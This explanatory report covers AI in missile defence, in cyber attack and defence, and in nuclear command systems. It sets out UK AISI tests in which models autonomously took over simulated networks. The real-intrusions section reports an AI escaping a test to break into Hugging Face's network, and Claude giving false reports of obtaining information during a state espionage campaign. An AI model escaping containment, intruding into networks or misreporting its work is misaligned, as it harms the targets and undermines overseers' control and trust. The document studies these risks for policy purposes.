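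Golden Dome's leaders have made more modest claims for AI. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, has called command and control its "secret sauce", according to *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026). In March 2026 he listed AI, directed energy and advanced data processing among the technologies needed to bring costs down, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* reports. Frank Lozano, an Army general, wants AI so that fewer people can run the system. *5 Ways Industry Is Collaborating to Develop Golden Dome* (Lyons-Burt, 2026) gives the example of checking that equipment keeps the same time as the satellites. That would be useful, but it is a much easier task than recognising a warhead inside a balloon.

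### Why a defence can look offensive

The Pentagon has not published a full design for Golden Dome, so the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates costs for Congress, drew up its own. The design in CBO's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) follows the president's order and has four layers of interceptors. One layer has 180 ground-based interceptors at three sites, about four times as many as the United States has now.

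Suppose a country has these 180 interceptors and each has a 50% chance of success, a figure chosen only for illustration. Its rival is the invented state with 200 missiles, each carrying one warhead. The table shows how many warheads would get through on average.

| Attack | Warheads that get through |
|---|---|
| All 200 warheads | 110 |
| 40 warheads that survived a first strike | 2 |
| The same 40, with 360 decoys that look identical | 31 |
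| The same, if software classifies 90% of objects correctly | 11 |
| The same, if software classifies 99% of objects correctly | 3 |

Against the full attack, the interceptors destroy 90 warheads and then run out. Against 40 surviving warheads, the country can fire four or five interceptors at each, and a warhead has only a 1 in 32 chance of getting past five. This calculation uses the leakage formula from the warship example, with more interceptors for each target.

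The 360 decoys remove most of that advantage. The defence has interceptors for only 180 of the 400 objects it now faces, so it destroys only nine real warheads. Software that classifies 90 per cent of objects correctly reduces the target list to 36 warheads and 36 decoys. About seven of those 36 warheads get through, along with the four that the software misclassified as decoys.

In this example, software helps most by telling warheads from decoys, which stops 28 more of the 40 warheads when done well. If there were no decoys and the country assigned its interceptors to the 40 warheads at random, about four would get through. Careful assignment would halve that number, and it doesn't require AI.

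A rival's leaders looking at the first two rows might well question the defence's purpose, because it would help a great deal if its owner struck first but would not save an owner that waited to be attacked, which 110 warheads would destroy anyway. The owner may have no plan to strike first, and may have built the interceptors because of North Korea, but they would be just as useful in a first strike.

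Missile defence can greatly increase the incentive to strike first. Without a defence, striking first reduces a country's expected damage once the chance of being attacked exceeds 20 per cent. With the defence and no decoys, the country is hit by 2 warheads if it strikes first and 110 if it strikes second, so the threshold falls below 2 per cent. If the rival adds nine decoys per warhead, those numbers rise to 31 and 191, and the threshold goes back up to 16 per cent. As before, this assumes that damage is proportional to the number of warheads that hit.

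Golden Dome gives rivals another reason for suspicion. Lamb and Grego (2026) point out in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* that Trump's order also calls for ways to defeat an enemy's missiles before launch. A planner in Beijing can therefore see, in the same document, a call for both the means to strike missiles first and a defence against the rest.

The example assumes that interceptors fail independently, but one bad component or one blinded radar could make them all miss. If they either all worked or all failed, with even odds, the attacker would face a 50 per cent chance that all 40 warheads arrived. A cautious president would care more about that chance than about the average. The example also ignores bombers, cruise missiles and the possibility that the rival fires its first few warheads at the radars.

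The rival also benefits because many missiles carry several warheads. If each of the 40 surviving missiles carried three, about 45 of the 120 warheads would get through even without decoys. However, the CBO design has three more layers of defence, and the defender could use its interceptors more efficiently if it had time to see which shots had missed. Nobody outside the programme knows the true success rate against a real attack, and perhaps nobody inside it does either.

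### What Golden Dome would cost

CBO put the cost of its design at about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The design could fully engage an attack by a country like North Korea, but a full-scale Russian or Chinese attack would overwhelm it.

Most of the money would go to interceptors in orbit. CBO's plan has 7,800 satellites, each carrying an interceptor that would hit missiles in the boost phase, before they could release decoys. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome* quotes the reasoning at length. The satellites would cost $22 million each and last about five years before the thin air at low altitude dragged them down, so the country would need about 30,000 over 20 years. The total would be $743 billion, or about $74 billion for each of the ten missiles the defence could engage at once.

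The Pentagon's figure is $185 billion over ten years. Guetlein responded to CBO's larger estimate by saying that CBO "is not estimating what I'm building", as quoted by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. He told Congress that outside groups take the cost of an old system and multiply it, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). He may be right, but outsiders can't check because the Pentagon refused CBO's requests for briefings that would have allowed a better estimate, as Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports. The two figures also cover different periods, and some of the interceptors may be funded from other budgets.

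In April 2026 Guetlein said that the technology for orbital interceptors exists, but that "what we do not know today is can we do it at scale" and affordably. If the interceptors can't be built at scale and affordably, the Pentagon will not put them into production, according to Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026). Twelve companies are competing for up to $3.2 billion in prizes and passed a first round of ground tests in August. Flight tests begin in 2027.

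### Limits that software cannot lift

The system needs thousands of satellites because a satellite in low orbit can't stay over North Korea. It crosses the area in minutes and spends the rest of its time elsewhere. CBO calculated that two shots at each of ten missiles would require 20 interceptors within reach at any moment, and that guaranteeing those 20 would take 7,800 in orbit, or about 390 for each one in reach.

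Stein and his colleagues, in their study for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, use a model from 1990 to work out such numbers. An interceptor's reach is its speed multiplied by the time it has, which is the missile's burn time minus the delay before the interceptor sets off:

*r* = *v* × (*t*(burn) − *t*(delay))

The interceptor can therefore cover a circle with an area of π*r*². For one interceptor to be within reach of a launch site at all times, these circles must cover the whole band of the Earth that the satellites fly over. For a constellation that covers everything up to the northern edge of North Korea, the band has an area of about 350 million square kilometres. The table gives the approximate number of satellites needed for each missile at an interceptor speed of four kilometres a second, based on a simplified version of the model.

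| Delay before the interceptor sets off | Missile that burns for 180 seconds | Missile that burns for 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds | 380 | 2,280 |
| 30 seconds | 310 | 1,410 |
| 15 seconds | 250 | 960 |
| None | 210 | 690 |

Better software can shorten only part of the delay. A 2003 study by the American Physical Society assumed a delay of 45 seconds for a solid-fuel missile. The missile took the first 30 seconds to climb high enough for satellites to detect it reliably above the clouds, and the other 15 were needed to work out where it was heading. Perfect software could remove those 15 seconds, reducing the number of satellites required from 380 to 310. Shortening the delay further would also require better sensors. Even with no delay, the defence would need about 210 satellites in orbit for each interceptor in the right place.

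The attacker can undo all of this by building a missile that burns faster, which no improvement in the defender's software can prevent. In the table, cutting the burn time from 180 to 100 seconds multiplies the number of satellites needed by three to six. According to Stein and colleagues, the physicist Richard Garwin estimated in 1990 that a 100-second missile would be only 5 per cent heavier than a normal one.

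The real numbers would be higher than those in the table, because interceptors take time to accelerate. In *The "Golden Dome"*, a talk to the American Physical Society, Lamb estimated that defending against one solid-fuel missile would take 4,000 interceptors, and against ten would take 40,000, with 30 seconds to assess the launch. Stein and his colleagues say that CBO's much lower figure appears to assume a delay of about 15 seconds, which would leave "functionally no decision time", and that the system might attack a peaceful space launch. Automation therefore reduces the number of interceptors needed partly by removing the people who might notice such a mistake.

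Fuel is another limit, because an interceptor has to leave its orbit, chase an accelerating target and still be able to swerve at the end. Booz Allen Hamilton, an American contractor, has proposed satellites weighing 40 to 80 kilograms. Wright calculates that the kill vehicle alone would weigh about 30 kilograms without fuel and tanks, and concludes that satellites this light could not do what the company promises. Even if an interceptor hits the booster, the warhead will probably survive. It would then fall short of its target, perhaps on another country, and could still explode.

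AI might also make interceptors cheaper, perhaps by the factor of ten that Pimpale expects. By CBO's figures, defending against each extra missile launched from the same place at the same time requires 780 more satellites. At a tenth of the present price, those satellites would cost about $1.7 billion every five years, still far more than a missile. Pimpale's argument works better for ground-based interceptors, which stay where they are needed and can last 20 years or more. But these are also the interceptors that decoys can defeat, so their value again depends on whether the defence can tell warheads from decoys.

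### Whether a limited defence would be safer

In September 2026 Guetlein gave the programme a narrower aim than the president's order did, saying the priority was defence against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack". A decapitation attack is a surprise strike on a country's leaders. The first stage, due by 2028, joins up existing weapons for this purpose, and a second stage with newer technology is due by 2035.

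Obering (2026), a former head of the US Missile Defense Agency, makes the supporters' case in *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs*, written for the Atlantic Council. He doubts that classic deterrence would work against North Korea or Iran, and cites an American intelligence projection that North Korea will have 50 intercontinental missiles by 2035. He also wants enough defence against Russia and China to protect America's ability to retaliate and to make an attacker doubt that its plan would work. He says AI, cheaper launches and better sensors have helped make a comprehensive system far more feasible than it was in the 1980s.

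The argument about doubt is serious. Suppose Russia considers firing a dozen missiles to frighten Washington into backing down in a regional war. If it expects most of them to be intercepted, it has to fire more, and a larger attack no longer looks like a warning. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* adds that missile defence gives leaders time and options in a crisis. A president who expects to stop a single stray missile has less reason to order retaliation within minutes.

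The same 180 interceptors, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, can be used to test how far a defence could do this. The attack sizes come from Lamb and Grego.

| Limited attack | Warheads | Get through without decoys | Get through with nine decoys per warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One missile launched by accident | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| A dozen missiles fired to coerce | 60 | 7 or 8 | 51 |
| One Russian submarine acting without orders | 100 | 30 | 91 |

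The defence works best against a single accidental launch, and nobody has a reason to object to that use. It works well against a coercive strike only if the attacker uses no decoys or the software can recognise them. Lamb and Grego think attacks of this size would include sophisticated countermeasures. They recommend cancelling the space-based interceptors now and relying on arms control and other ways of reducing risk. They argue that the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defence over seven decades without showing that any system could stop even one long-range missile under the conditions of a nuclear attack.

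A missile defence with a limited aim can also have wider effects. CBO suggests that a defence against small raids could push an enemy towards a large attack that the enemy knows would succeed. Retaliation with the 40 warheads left after a first strike would also be a small attack, so a system that can stop 40 North Korean warheads can stop 40 surviving Chinese ones, unless the Chinese decoys are better.

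Some missile defences leave a rival able to retaliate. Panda (2026), in *For homeland missile defense, think Golden Zones, not a Golden Dome*, argues that a shield over the whole country would make nuclear war more likely, and that protecting selected zones would be less destabilising. Terminal interceptors cover a small area, so a battery beside a command post or a missile field protects a country's power to retaliate but leaves its cities exposed to a rival's retaliation. The midcourse interceptors in Alaska and California can reach warheads heading for almost anywhere in the country, and orbital interceptors can engage a missile wherever it is heading. Beijing and Moscow should therefore find Guetlein's first stage fairly easy to accept if it relies on terminal defences around leaders, but his stated purpose won't reassure them much if it relies on more midcourse interceptors.

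### What China and Russia have said and built

China objected as soon as Trump presented the plan in May 2025. Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, said it carried "clear offensive implications" and would increase the risk of an arms race in space, according to TRT World. Russia's first response was milder. Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, called the project a "sovereign matter" for the United States and said there were no details yet to assess. Moscow has also called it a "very destabilizing initiative". CSIS's *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity* quotes that phrase and argues in response that China and Russia had been expanding their nuclear and missile forces for years.

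Official statements are weak evidence of motive, because a government that wanted more missiles for reasons other than missile defence would say the same things. The weapons themselves are better evidence, because some of their features, though not all, would be a waste of money if missile defence did not exist.

The clearest example of a response to missile defence is Russia's Topol-M missile, approved in 2000. It burns much faster than its predecessor, reportedly to make it harder to intercept. A fast burn carries a weight penalty and brings little benefit unless someone is trying to hit the missile during the boost phase. Russia accepted that penalty to counter orbital interceptors, which the United States had cancelled in 1993 before deploying any. More recently, Russia has tested missiles that give every warhead its own small motor, so that one interceptor can't destroy them all. Wright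 reports that a new missile, the Yars-M, uses this design, partly to complicate defences.

The Sarmat, a very large missile that had its second successful test in May 2026, seems to be only partly a response to missile defence. It replaces similar, ageing Soviet missiles that Russia would probably have wanted to replace anyway. But Putin has suggested it can reach the United States over the South Pole. That route is much longer, and its main attraction is that most American radars and interceptors face the other way.

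In 2018 Putin presented several new weapons as a direct response to America's withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited missile defences. They include Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and Poseidon, the underwater drone also known as Status-6. Both would avoid interceptors built to stop ballistic missiles, but they are far more elaborate than Russia needed. It could have put more warheads on its existing missiles, which Lamb and Grego call the simplest answer to a missile defence, and America's 44 interceptors would not have stopped them. Prestige and the interests of the design bureaus probably explain part of Russia's choice. An article in War on the Rocks acknowledges that the justifications for these weapons may look like cynical stunts, but still expects Golden Dome to encourage more weapons of this sort.

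China's expansion is harder to explain. Analysts discovered three fields with about 320 missile silos in 2021, four years before Trump's order, so Golden Dome can't have caused them. The older midcourse defence might have contributed, because even a modest defence is a problem for a small arsenal. If 20 Chinese warheads had survived a first strike, America's 44 interceptors, each with a 50% chance of hitting, would have stopped all but four or five. But a larger arsenal is also the right response to better American missiles and satellites, even if America can't intercept the warheads that survive a first strike. The number of silos fits both explanations, but China's interest in weapons that circle the Earth before coming down fits missile defence better, because they can approach from an unexpected direction.

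Russia also fears that satellites will find its mobile missiles. Peresvet, a truck-mounted laser, is meant to dazzle those satellites, and Russia had deployed it with at least five mobile missile divisions by 2019. Russia would want this laser even if the United States had no interceptors.

Missile defence has clearly shaped how Russia designs its missiles. It has probably also led Russia and China to build more of them, though nobody can tell how many more, because both countries had other reasons to build. CBO is similarly uncertain about how they will respond in future. They could already overwhelm the system it costed, but they might enlarge their arsenals anyway to be sure of it. AI could add to that pressure even if it doesn't improve the defence, because a Chinese planner can't inspect the software that sorts warheads from decoys and may assume that it works.

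How a country responds to missile defence affects the risk of war. Stein and his colleagues describe a Soviet plan from the 1980s for defeating orbital interceptors, which Chinese officials reportedly said they would copy. Half of the plan was to build more missiles, decoys and faster motors, which restore the power to retaliate. These may feed an arms race, but they give nobody a reason to fire early. The other half was to build weapons that could destroy the satellites, including ground-launched missiles, lasers and mines in orbit. An American study in 1990 estimated that small ground-launched weapons could destroy interceptor satellites for about a fortieth of what the satellites cost.

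Anti-satellite weapons are tempting because they are cheap, but they only help a country that uses them before launching its own missiles. In a crisis, China might shoot down a few dozen US missile-defence satellites to preserve its ability to retaliate. US leaders would see the resulting gap in their defences as preparation for an attack.

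## AI in cyber attack and cyber defence

A state that wants to disable an opponent's satellites or radars could also attack the computers that run them. AI's progress at hacking is easier to follow than its progress with drones or missile defence, because a British government institute has tested models on it since 2023. In 2024 the best models could barely manage beginners' exercises. By late 2026 two models could take over a well-secured test network without human help. Whether this helps attackers more than defenders depends largely on how quickly people repair the flaws that AI finds.

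### The stages of a cyber operation

A state's cyber operation usually starts with a search for a flaw in software that the target uses, either a new one or a known one that the target has not repaired. The state's operators then use the flaw to gain access, though many intruders get in without discovering anything new. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports figures from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, showing that 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began through an application open to the internet, a remote-access service, a genuine account used by an intruder, or a message that tricked someone into helping.

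The first computer an intruder reaches rarely holds the secrets or runs the equipment they are after. The intruder usually has to move through the network, gaining passwords and wider permissions, until they control the machines that do. They can then copy files, delete them or stop a machine. An intruder may stay for months to spy, or wait for an order before sabotaging anything.

Cyberattacks take skilled people. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) argues that trained attackers have so far been scarcer than vulnerable companies. It cites a 2017 study in which turning a flaw into a working attack took about three weeks on average. The shortage also limits what armed forces can do. According to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, cyber operations can be hard to use for military goals because commanders have to plan them well in advance.

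AI can speed up the early and middle stages of a cyber operation. Andrew Lohn, who co-wrote the 2018 RAND study, is now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In his CSET paper, *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, he lists reconnaissance, working out how a finished program functions, and writing code that exploits a flaw. He expects less change in decisions about whom to attack and why, because officials will probably want to keep control of those decisions and AI can't settle their disagreements about priorities. An operation could therefore still have to wait for ministers to agree, even if AI saves weeks of staff work.

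### From beginners' exercises to whole networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the British tests, the simplest of which are short tasks that each involve finding and exploiting a weakness. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models could do apprentice-level tasks in 2023, and in 2025 they began completing expert-level ones, which typically require ten years' experience.

A real intrusion links dozens of steps, so AISI also builds simulated company networks. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers, and an attacker must complete 32 steps to get from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, from the American company Anthropic, became the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos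 Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model completed 16.

By May a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Each version had ten attempts, so luck could account for much of the difference between them. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which is a clearer sign of progress because no model had completed it before. Cooling Tower focuses on operational technology, the computers that control industrial machinery.

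AISI tracks the pace of improvement by the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time, measured in the hours a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which means nearly tripling in a year. In February 2026 it cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, equivalent to almost sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

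Only six of the tasks behind these estimates would take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI has timed few people on them. The two newest models solved nearly all six, so the tests could no longer measure the limit of the models' abilities. AISI also limits how much text a model can process on each task, which keeps the results comparable over time but understates what the models can do.

AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, which belongs to a fictional research company. Unlike The Last Ones, it has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The model has to gain administrative control of the research section without hints. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that these two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it.

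GPT-6.2 Astra solved a cybersecurity simulation in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were 80 per cent, it would succeed 12 times in a row only about 7 per cent of the time, so its true rate in this setting is probably higher. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), so an attacker could make about 200 attempts for the price of one LUCAS drone.

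Both models ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier cyber ranges. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI thinks they can probably do more than the test showed. Progress during 2026 also exceeded AISI's forecasts, even though AISI kept raising them.

OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber in September 2026, the first of its models to reach that level. One criterion for this level in the company's 2025 safety framework is that a model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy tests something close to that. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, a Romanian report, says the models' behaviour supports OpenAI's rating of both as Critical. The independent test is better evidence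 than OpenAI's rating, because a company might gain from making its product sound powerful.

### How test ranges differ from defended networks

Zero Energy had automated protection, but nobody was watching the network or responding to alerts. AISI had switched off a Windows security feature because it worked badly in the simulation, and had disabled the models' safeguards against helping attackers. A setup error also let the models reach internal services from the start, so they skipped part of the break-in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the NCSC, who warns against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably defeat any hardened organisation. The test also does not show that a model could evade a capable security team.

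An important military network is likely to have a team of defenders, and may have no connection to the internet. An intruder that sets off alarms for 15 hours could lose access before it finishes. Staying hidden matters even more if the access is meant for a future war, because the access is useless if defenders remove it first. AISI's ranges measure whether a model reaches the end, and a model that does so every time might still be unable to go unnoticed for a year.

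Real networks are easier to attack in some ways. Zero Energy had no careless users or forgotten old machines, and Haigh thinks it may be more secure than many live company networks. AISI cautions that few companies still run everything on their own premises, as Zero Energy does. That setup may be more common in armed forces, which keep some of their secret systems on separate computers.

### AI in real intrusions

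The best-known case of AI in state espionage became public in November 2025, when Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. The AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, by Anthropic's estimate, and people stepped in at a handful of decision points. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and some of Claude's reports of obtaining information were false. Although the 80 to 90 per cent figure is the company's own, Anthropic could see how the group was using its model, and it disclosed the false reports even though they reflect badly on its product.

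Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) calls this the first large-scale espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI, and describes two later cases. In July 2026, AI from OpenAI escaped from a test and broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, suspected Chinese attackers reportedly used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country. Booz Allen sells cyber services and wants the United States to invest more in them, so its claim that autonomous cyber operations have arrived deserves some caution. But the Hugging Face case partly answers the objection about test ranges, since the network was real and in use.

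These cases concern getting into networks and, in the Anthropic case, stealing information. They provide much less evidence that AI can cause physical or military damage, the last stage of an operation and the one that would matter most in a war.

### Finding flaws and repairing them

Attackers and defenders can use the same models, so better models do not by themselves favour either side. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers, nine that it favours defenders, and 48 claims about its general character. He asked how AI would change each one. He identified 44 expected effects but reached no single answer, and he calls the individual judgements preliminary.

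His shorter report for CSET gives a more useful condition. AI should make networks safer overall as long as it does not find flaws faster than defenders can deal with them. Dealing with a flaw includes installing the patch, which takes time and which the earlier software model left out. The patch can also show attackers where the flaw was.

Suppose a software company releases a patch, and attackers who learn of the flaw that day take three weeks to build a working attack. The table compares them with attackers who use AI to build one in a day.

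| Days until the organisation installs the patch | Days at risk if attackers need 21 days | Days at risk if attackers need 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 | 0 | 13 |
| 60 | 39 | 59 |

The organisation that takes 60 days gains the most exposure, 20 days, but it was already at risk. The one that takes 14 days was safe before and now has 13 days of exposure, even though its own work is no worse. Murphy and Stone similarly conclude that slow organisations can't just copy today's best defenders, because they will have to repair flaws faster than those defenders do now. Haigh advises fixing flaws within hours.

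Fast repair is risky because a faulty patch can stop the system it was supposed to protect. Defenders therefore test patches first, and they often have to restart machines to install them. Attackers care less about errors, since a failed attempt may do them little harm. Lohn concludes that defenders would gain more from AI that does simple jobs reliably than from AI that is occasionally brilliant. He also wants governments to fund ways to patch systems while they run, and software that engineers can mathematically prove to be secure. Only a few small pieces of software have such proofs yet.

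Some equipment can't be repaired quickly at any price. ITPro reports that energy companies still depend on old systems never designed to connect to the internet, and that older industrial machines may not support modern security. Haigh advises owners to take a system offline if they can't scan, patch or monitor it, but this is harder when the system runs a power station.

New software also adds to defenders' work. As War on the Rocks points out, AI-assisted programming sometimes produces insecure code, and Lohn expects AI to increase the total amount of code that needs protecting. But the same tools can check code before anyone uses it. Murphy and Stone note that Google used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that human reviewers had missed. The developers fixed it before release, so no user had to install a patch. Checking code before release is probably where AI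 helps defenders most, if companies do it routinely.

Inside a network, defenders have other advantages. They can slow suspicious connections or require a person's approval before anyone deletes important files. They can also run large models on their own servers, while an intruder may have to keep its computing and data transfers small to avoid notice. In May 2025 Lohn also thought layered defences looked promising against large numbers of intelligent attackers.

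By December he was more worried. CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025) summarises his view that layered defence may break down against attackers who adapt and operate at scale. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a network has four layers and each stops nine attempts in ten. An attacker that has to get through all four in one go succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. If it can instead keep its progress after each layer and learn how to approach the next, it needs about ten attempts per layer, or 40 in all. Layers remain useful if a person or an automated system notices the early failures and removes the intruder, but Zero Energy had no such response.

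CNAS finds that AI has so far benefited defenders, who have used it to respond quickly to new threats, but warns that more autonomous models could give attackers the advantage. The 2026 test results support that warning but don't confirm it, because AISI has not published an equally demanding test of AI in cyber defence.

### Poorly defended organisations

Large technology companies employ specialists to look for flaws and can adopt new tools quickly. Murphy and Stone contrast them with "trailing-edge" organisations, which rely on old software and have too few security staff. In a British government survey they cite, only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 per cent used two-factor authentication, and 19 per cent had given staff security training in the past year.

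Neglecting security could make business sense while attacks on a company were unprofitable. If an intrusion takes $20,000 of skilled labour and the attacker expects to gain $5,000, the attack is not worth attempting. If AI cuts the cost to $200, thousands of similar companies become worth attacking, even though their defences have not changed. Murphy and Stone expect many of them to spend more on defence only after attackers have done them substantial damage.

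A major power at war would depend on such organisations for food, fuel, repairs and transport. In The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, argues that AI lets attackers find and exploit neglected weaknesses on a far larger scale, but has not created new ways to attack. He blames decades of "doing tech on the cheap", and considers China the country best placed to use AI against British infrastructure. China denies planning such attacks. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) also predicts that AI will change the speed and scale of hostile operations much more than their goals.

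### How long one state could stay ahead

The strongest models belong to a few American companies, which can monitor users and refuse access. But anyone, including a rival state, can download an open-weight model, modify it and run it in private. The gap between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones is therefore roughly the furthest behind that a determined state has to be.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that these models trail the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. China's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as a closed model from February on short tasks and one from November 2025 on the simulated networks. A long run cost an estimated $46, compared with about $85 for the closed models. If the same lag applied to GPT-6 Astra, a model of similar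 ability would become available for anyone to download between January and April 2027.

The lag may change. AISI cautions that it can't predict from its result whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps of April 2026. Britain and the United States later tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model, and found it the best open-weight model so far but still far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. China and the United States may also have stronger models that they haven't released.

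Even a seven-month lead is short compared with the years Pimpale thinks a state would need to build a system for tracking submarines. During those seven months, defenders with the best models can find and fix flaws in their own software. Attackers who later run a similar model would find many of the same flaws already fixed, but only where organisations had installed the patches in time, which many fail to do. A government with early access could also use the lead to break into its rivals' networks, and it might keep some of that access after the lead ended.

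### Whether cyberattacks can do lasting harm

Sceptics doubt that AI-enabled cyberattacks would decide a conflict between major powers. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, points out that cyberattacks have been costly but have never disabled an adversary's whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had every reason to use its full cyber arsenal. He accepts that AI could become far better than people at finding and exploiting flaws. But states have already taken steps to protect their most critical systems, and he sees no reliable way for even a very advanced AI to cross an air gap (the physical separation of a computer from outside networks).

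The damage from cyberattacks also tends to be brief. Attackers have cut power in Ukraine and shut down the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel in the United States, but engineers restored both. Lohn reports that many scholars regard the effects of cyberattacks as small and reversible, and that other writers describe them as unpredictable. An attack can also stop working when the target changes its software. A general who needs to disable a radar at a particular time may therefore prefer a missile.

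The results from 2026 weaken this case in one respect. The record Weisiger cites comes almost entirely from a period when people did most of the work, and AI could greatly increase the number of attacks a state can run at once. Suppose defenders need two days to restore each site. If the attacker disables one site a week, an average of 0.3 sites are down at any time. If it disables 70 a week, the average is 20, even though each outage still lasts two days. Repairs would also slow down if the same engineers had to visit every site. If AI instead halved the repair time, the average would fall to 10.

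AI might also make cyberattacks easier to use in a crisis. Lohn expects faster preparation to give leaders more options that fit events as they unfold, and thinks attackers could more quickly regain access they had lost. This would partly address the complaint that cyber operations take too long to plan. It would do less to reduce uncertainty about whether an attack will work, because attackers cannot fully rehearse on the real target.

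The tests provide little evidence about whether AI can cross air gaps, since AISI gave the models a connection to the network they were attacking. Attackers have crossed an air gap before, when Stuxnet reached an Iranian plant whose control systems had no internet connection. But that operation was expensive, and nothing published in 2026 shows that AI would have made it cheap.

A series of two-day outages is a poor way to defeat a country, but it could matter a great deal if it shut down radars or communications in the first two days of a war, when leaders would be trying to find out whether a larger attack was coming.

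## Cyber intrusions into nuclear command systems

Nuclear command and control consists of the sensors, communications and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack and order or withhold nuclear use. An intruder could alarm leaders without damaging any of these systems. If a state finds foreign code in its missile-warning network during a crisis, it may be unable to tell whether the code is there to spy or to prepare an attack, and may assume the worst. This could lead to inadvertent escalation, in which one side takes an action without expecting the other to find it so threatening. States have so far shown a good deal of restraint over cyberattacks, but the public evidence for this comes from much less dangerous situations.

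### How the parts fit together

Nuclear command systems, like missile defence, rely on satellites and radars to detect an attack. Processing centres combine the readings and warn leaders, whose orders go out to crews in silos, submarines and aircraft. Cables, satellites and radio relays connect all of these. According to *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026), cables are the safest links because a hacker needs physical access to them, though this is easier to get at sea than on a state's own territory. Only a few command posts can order a launch, so losing them could paralyse the whole force. Governments accept this weakness because having few posts helps to prevent a launch by a rogue officer.

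Much of this equipment also serves conventional forces, as America's early-warning satellites do. *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) warns that non-nuclear weapons can increasingly threaten such shared systems. A Carnegie report by Russian and Chinese teams uses "entanglement" more broadly, to include missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads.

States use the same equipment for nuclear and conventional missions partly to save money. For most of the nuclear age, Schneider writes, launch warning relied on a few satellites that rarely did conventional work. Digital data is easy to send to everyone who can use it, so sensors increasingly serve both purposes. AI gives armed forces another reason to share, because machine learning benefits from large, standardised datasets. They therefore combine readings from many sensors in a few processing centres, which handle both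 nuclear and conventional warnings.

This makes the loss of a sensor less serious but the loss of a centre more so. Suppose that a state can detect an attack with any five of its ten sensors, and that a hacker has a 20 per cent chance of disabling each one. The hacker would have to disable at least six to blind the state, and would have about a 0.6 per cent chance of doing so. If all ten sensors report through a single centre, and the hacker has a 20 per cent chance of disabling that too, the chance of blinding the state rises more than 30-fold, to about 20 per cent. A backup centre with separate weaknesses would cut it to about 5 per cent. The sensors also need to differ, because a flaw in a shared part could disable them all together.

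Schneider thinks false data is more dangerous than lost data, because even small changes could make operators distrust everything on their screens. Stuxnet showed staff at an Iranian nuclear plant false, normal readings while it damaged the machines.

Separating nuclear networks from conventional ones would reduce the risk of hitting a nuclear system by accident, but it would be expensive. Schneider also points out that an attacker who knows a network is purely nuclear can be surer of what attacking it would achieve. If that network also depends on a few large centres, a deliberate first strike could look more promising.

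### An intruder in the warning network

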